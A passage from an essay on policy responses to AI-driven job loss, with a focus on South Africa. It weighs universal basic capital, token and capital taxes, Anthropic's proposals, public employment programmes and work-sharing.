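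They prefer to give everyone shares in the capital itself, a policy called universal basic capital. People would receive dividends that grew with the economy, and would not depend on the finance minister for an increase each year. Nobody could sell their shares, because otherwise poor people would probably sell and ownership would concentrate again. One version would set each company's contribution according to its sales in a country, which could give South Africans a claim on foreign AI companies. This is close to James Ferguson's idea of a rightful share, and it has the same problem that somebody has to make the present owners give up part of what they own.

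A tax on the use of AI software, often called a token tax, could reduce inequality at first. But in the model by Growiec and colleagues, software's share of income shrinks as it becomes abundant, so the tax eventually raises very little. A tax on income from physical capital would keep raising revenue. If all income came from capital, and the state taxed it at 50% and divided the money equally, the gap between any two people's incomes would halve.

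AI companies have begun to make their own proposals. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* puts expanded unemployment insurance first if unemployment reaches 10%. For much higher unemployment, it suggests, with less certainty, new taxes and possibly a basic income, public investment funds or shares for citizens. According to Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?*, Anthropic pledged $350 million to work on solutions, which is very small compared with the costs calculated above.

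Gene Sperling, an adviser to three American presidents, thinks governments should aim for full employment instead of compensating people with cash. As Irwin and Brown report, he wants to use the gains from AI to pay for jobs in care, education and public services. His proposal fits what unemployed South Africans say they want. There is also tentative evidence that the Community Work Programme reduced rioting and crime in parts of South Africa.

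Public jobs can also become a way to keep people quiet. Tunisia's government hired thousands of people around Gafsa and gave them little to do, but protesters kept blocking the mines. In the Gulf states, where most working citizens have had government jobs, Chan and colleagues found that citizens had high wellbeing but also depended on the state and were reluctant to accept ordinary wages. Public jobs would work best where people prefer a human even if a machine is cheaper, as many might for the care of children and old people.

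Governments could also share out the remaining work. If employment fell from 95 to 70 people per 100 in the labour force, giving everyone who had worked before a job would mean cutting a 40-hour week to

40 × (70 ÷ 95) = 29.5 hours

and each worker's pay would fall by about a quarter unless hourly wages rose or the state made up the difference. South Africa has little experience with this. Germany subsidised shorter hours in the recession of 2009, and its unemployment hardly rose, but the firms involved mostly needed to keep skilled workers until orders returned. Sharing work is harder when the remaining jobs need different skills. An unemployed translator cannot take over ten hours of a surgeon's week.
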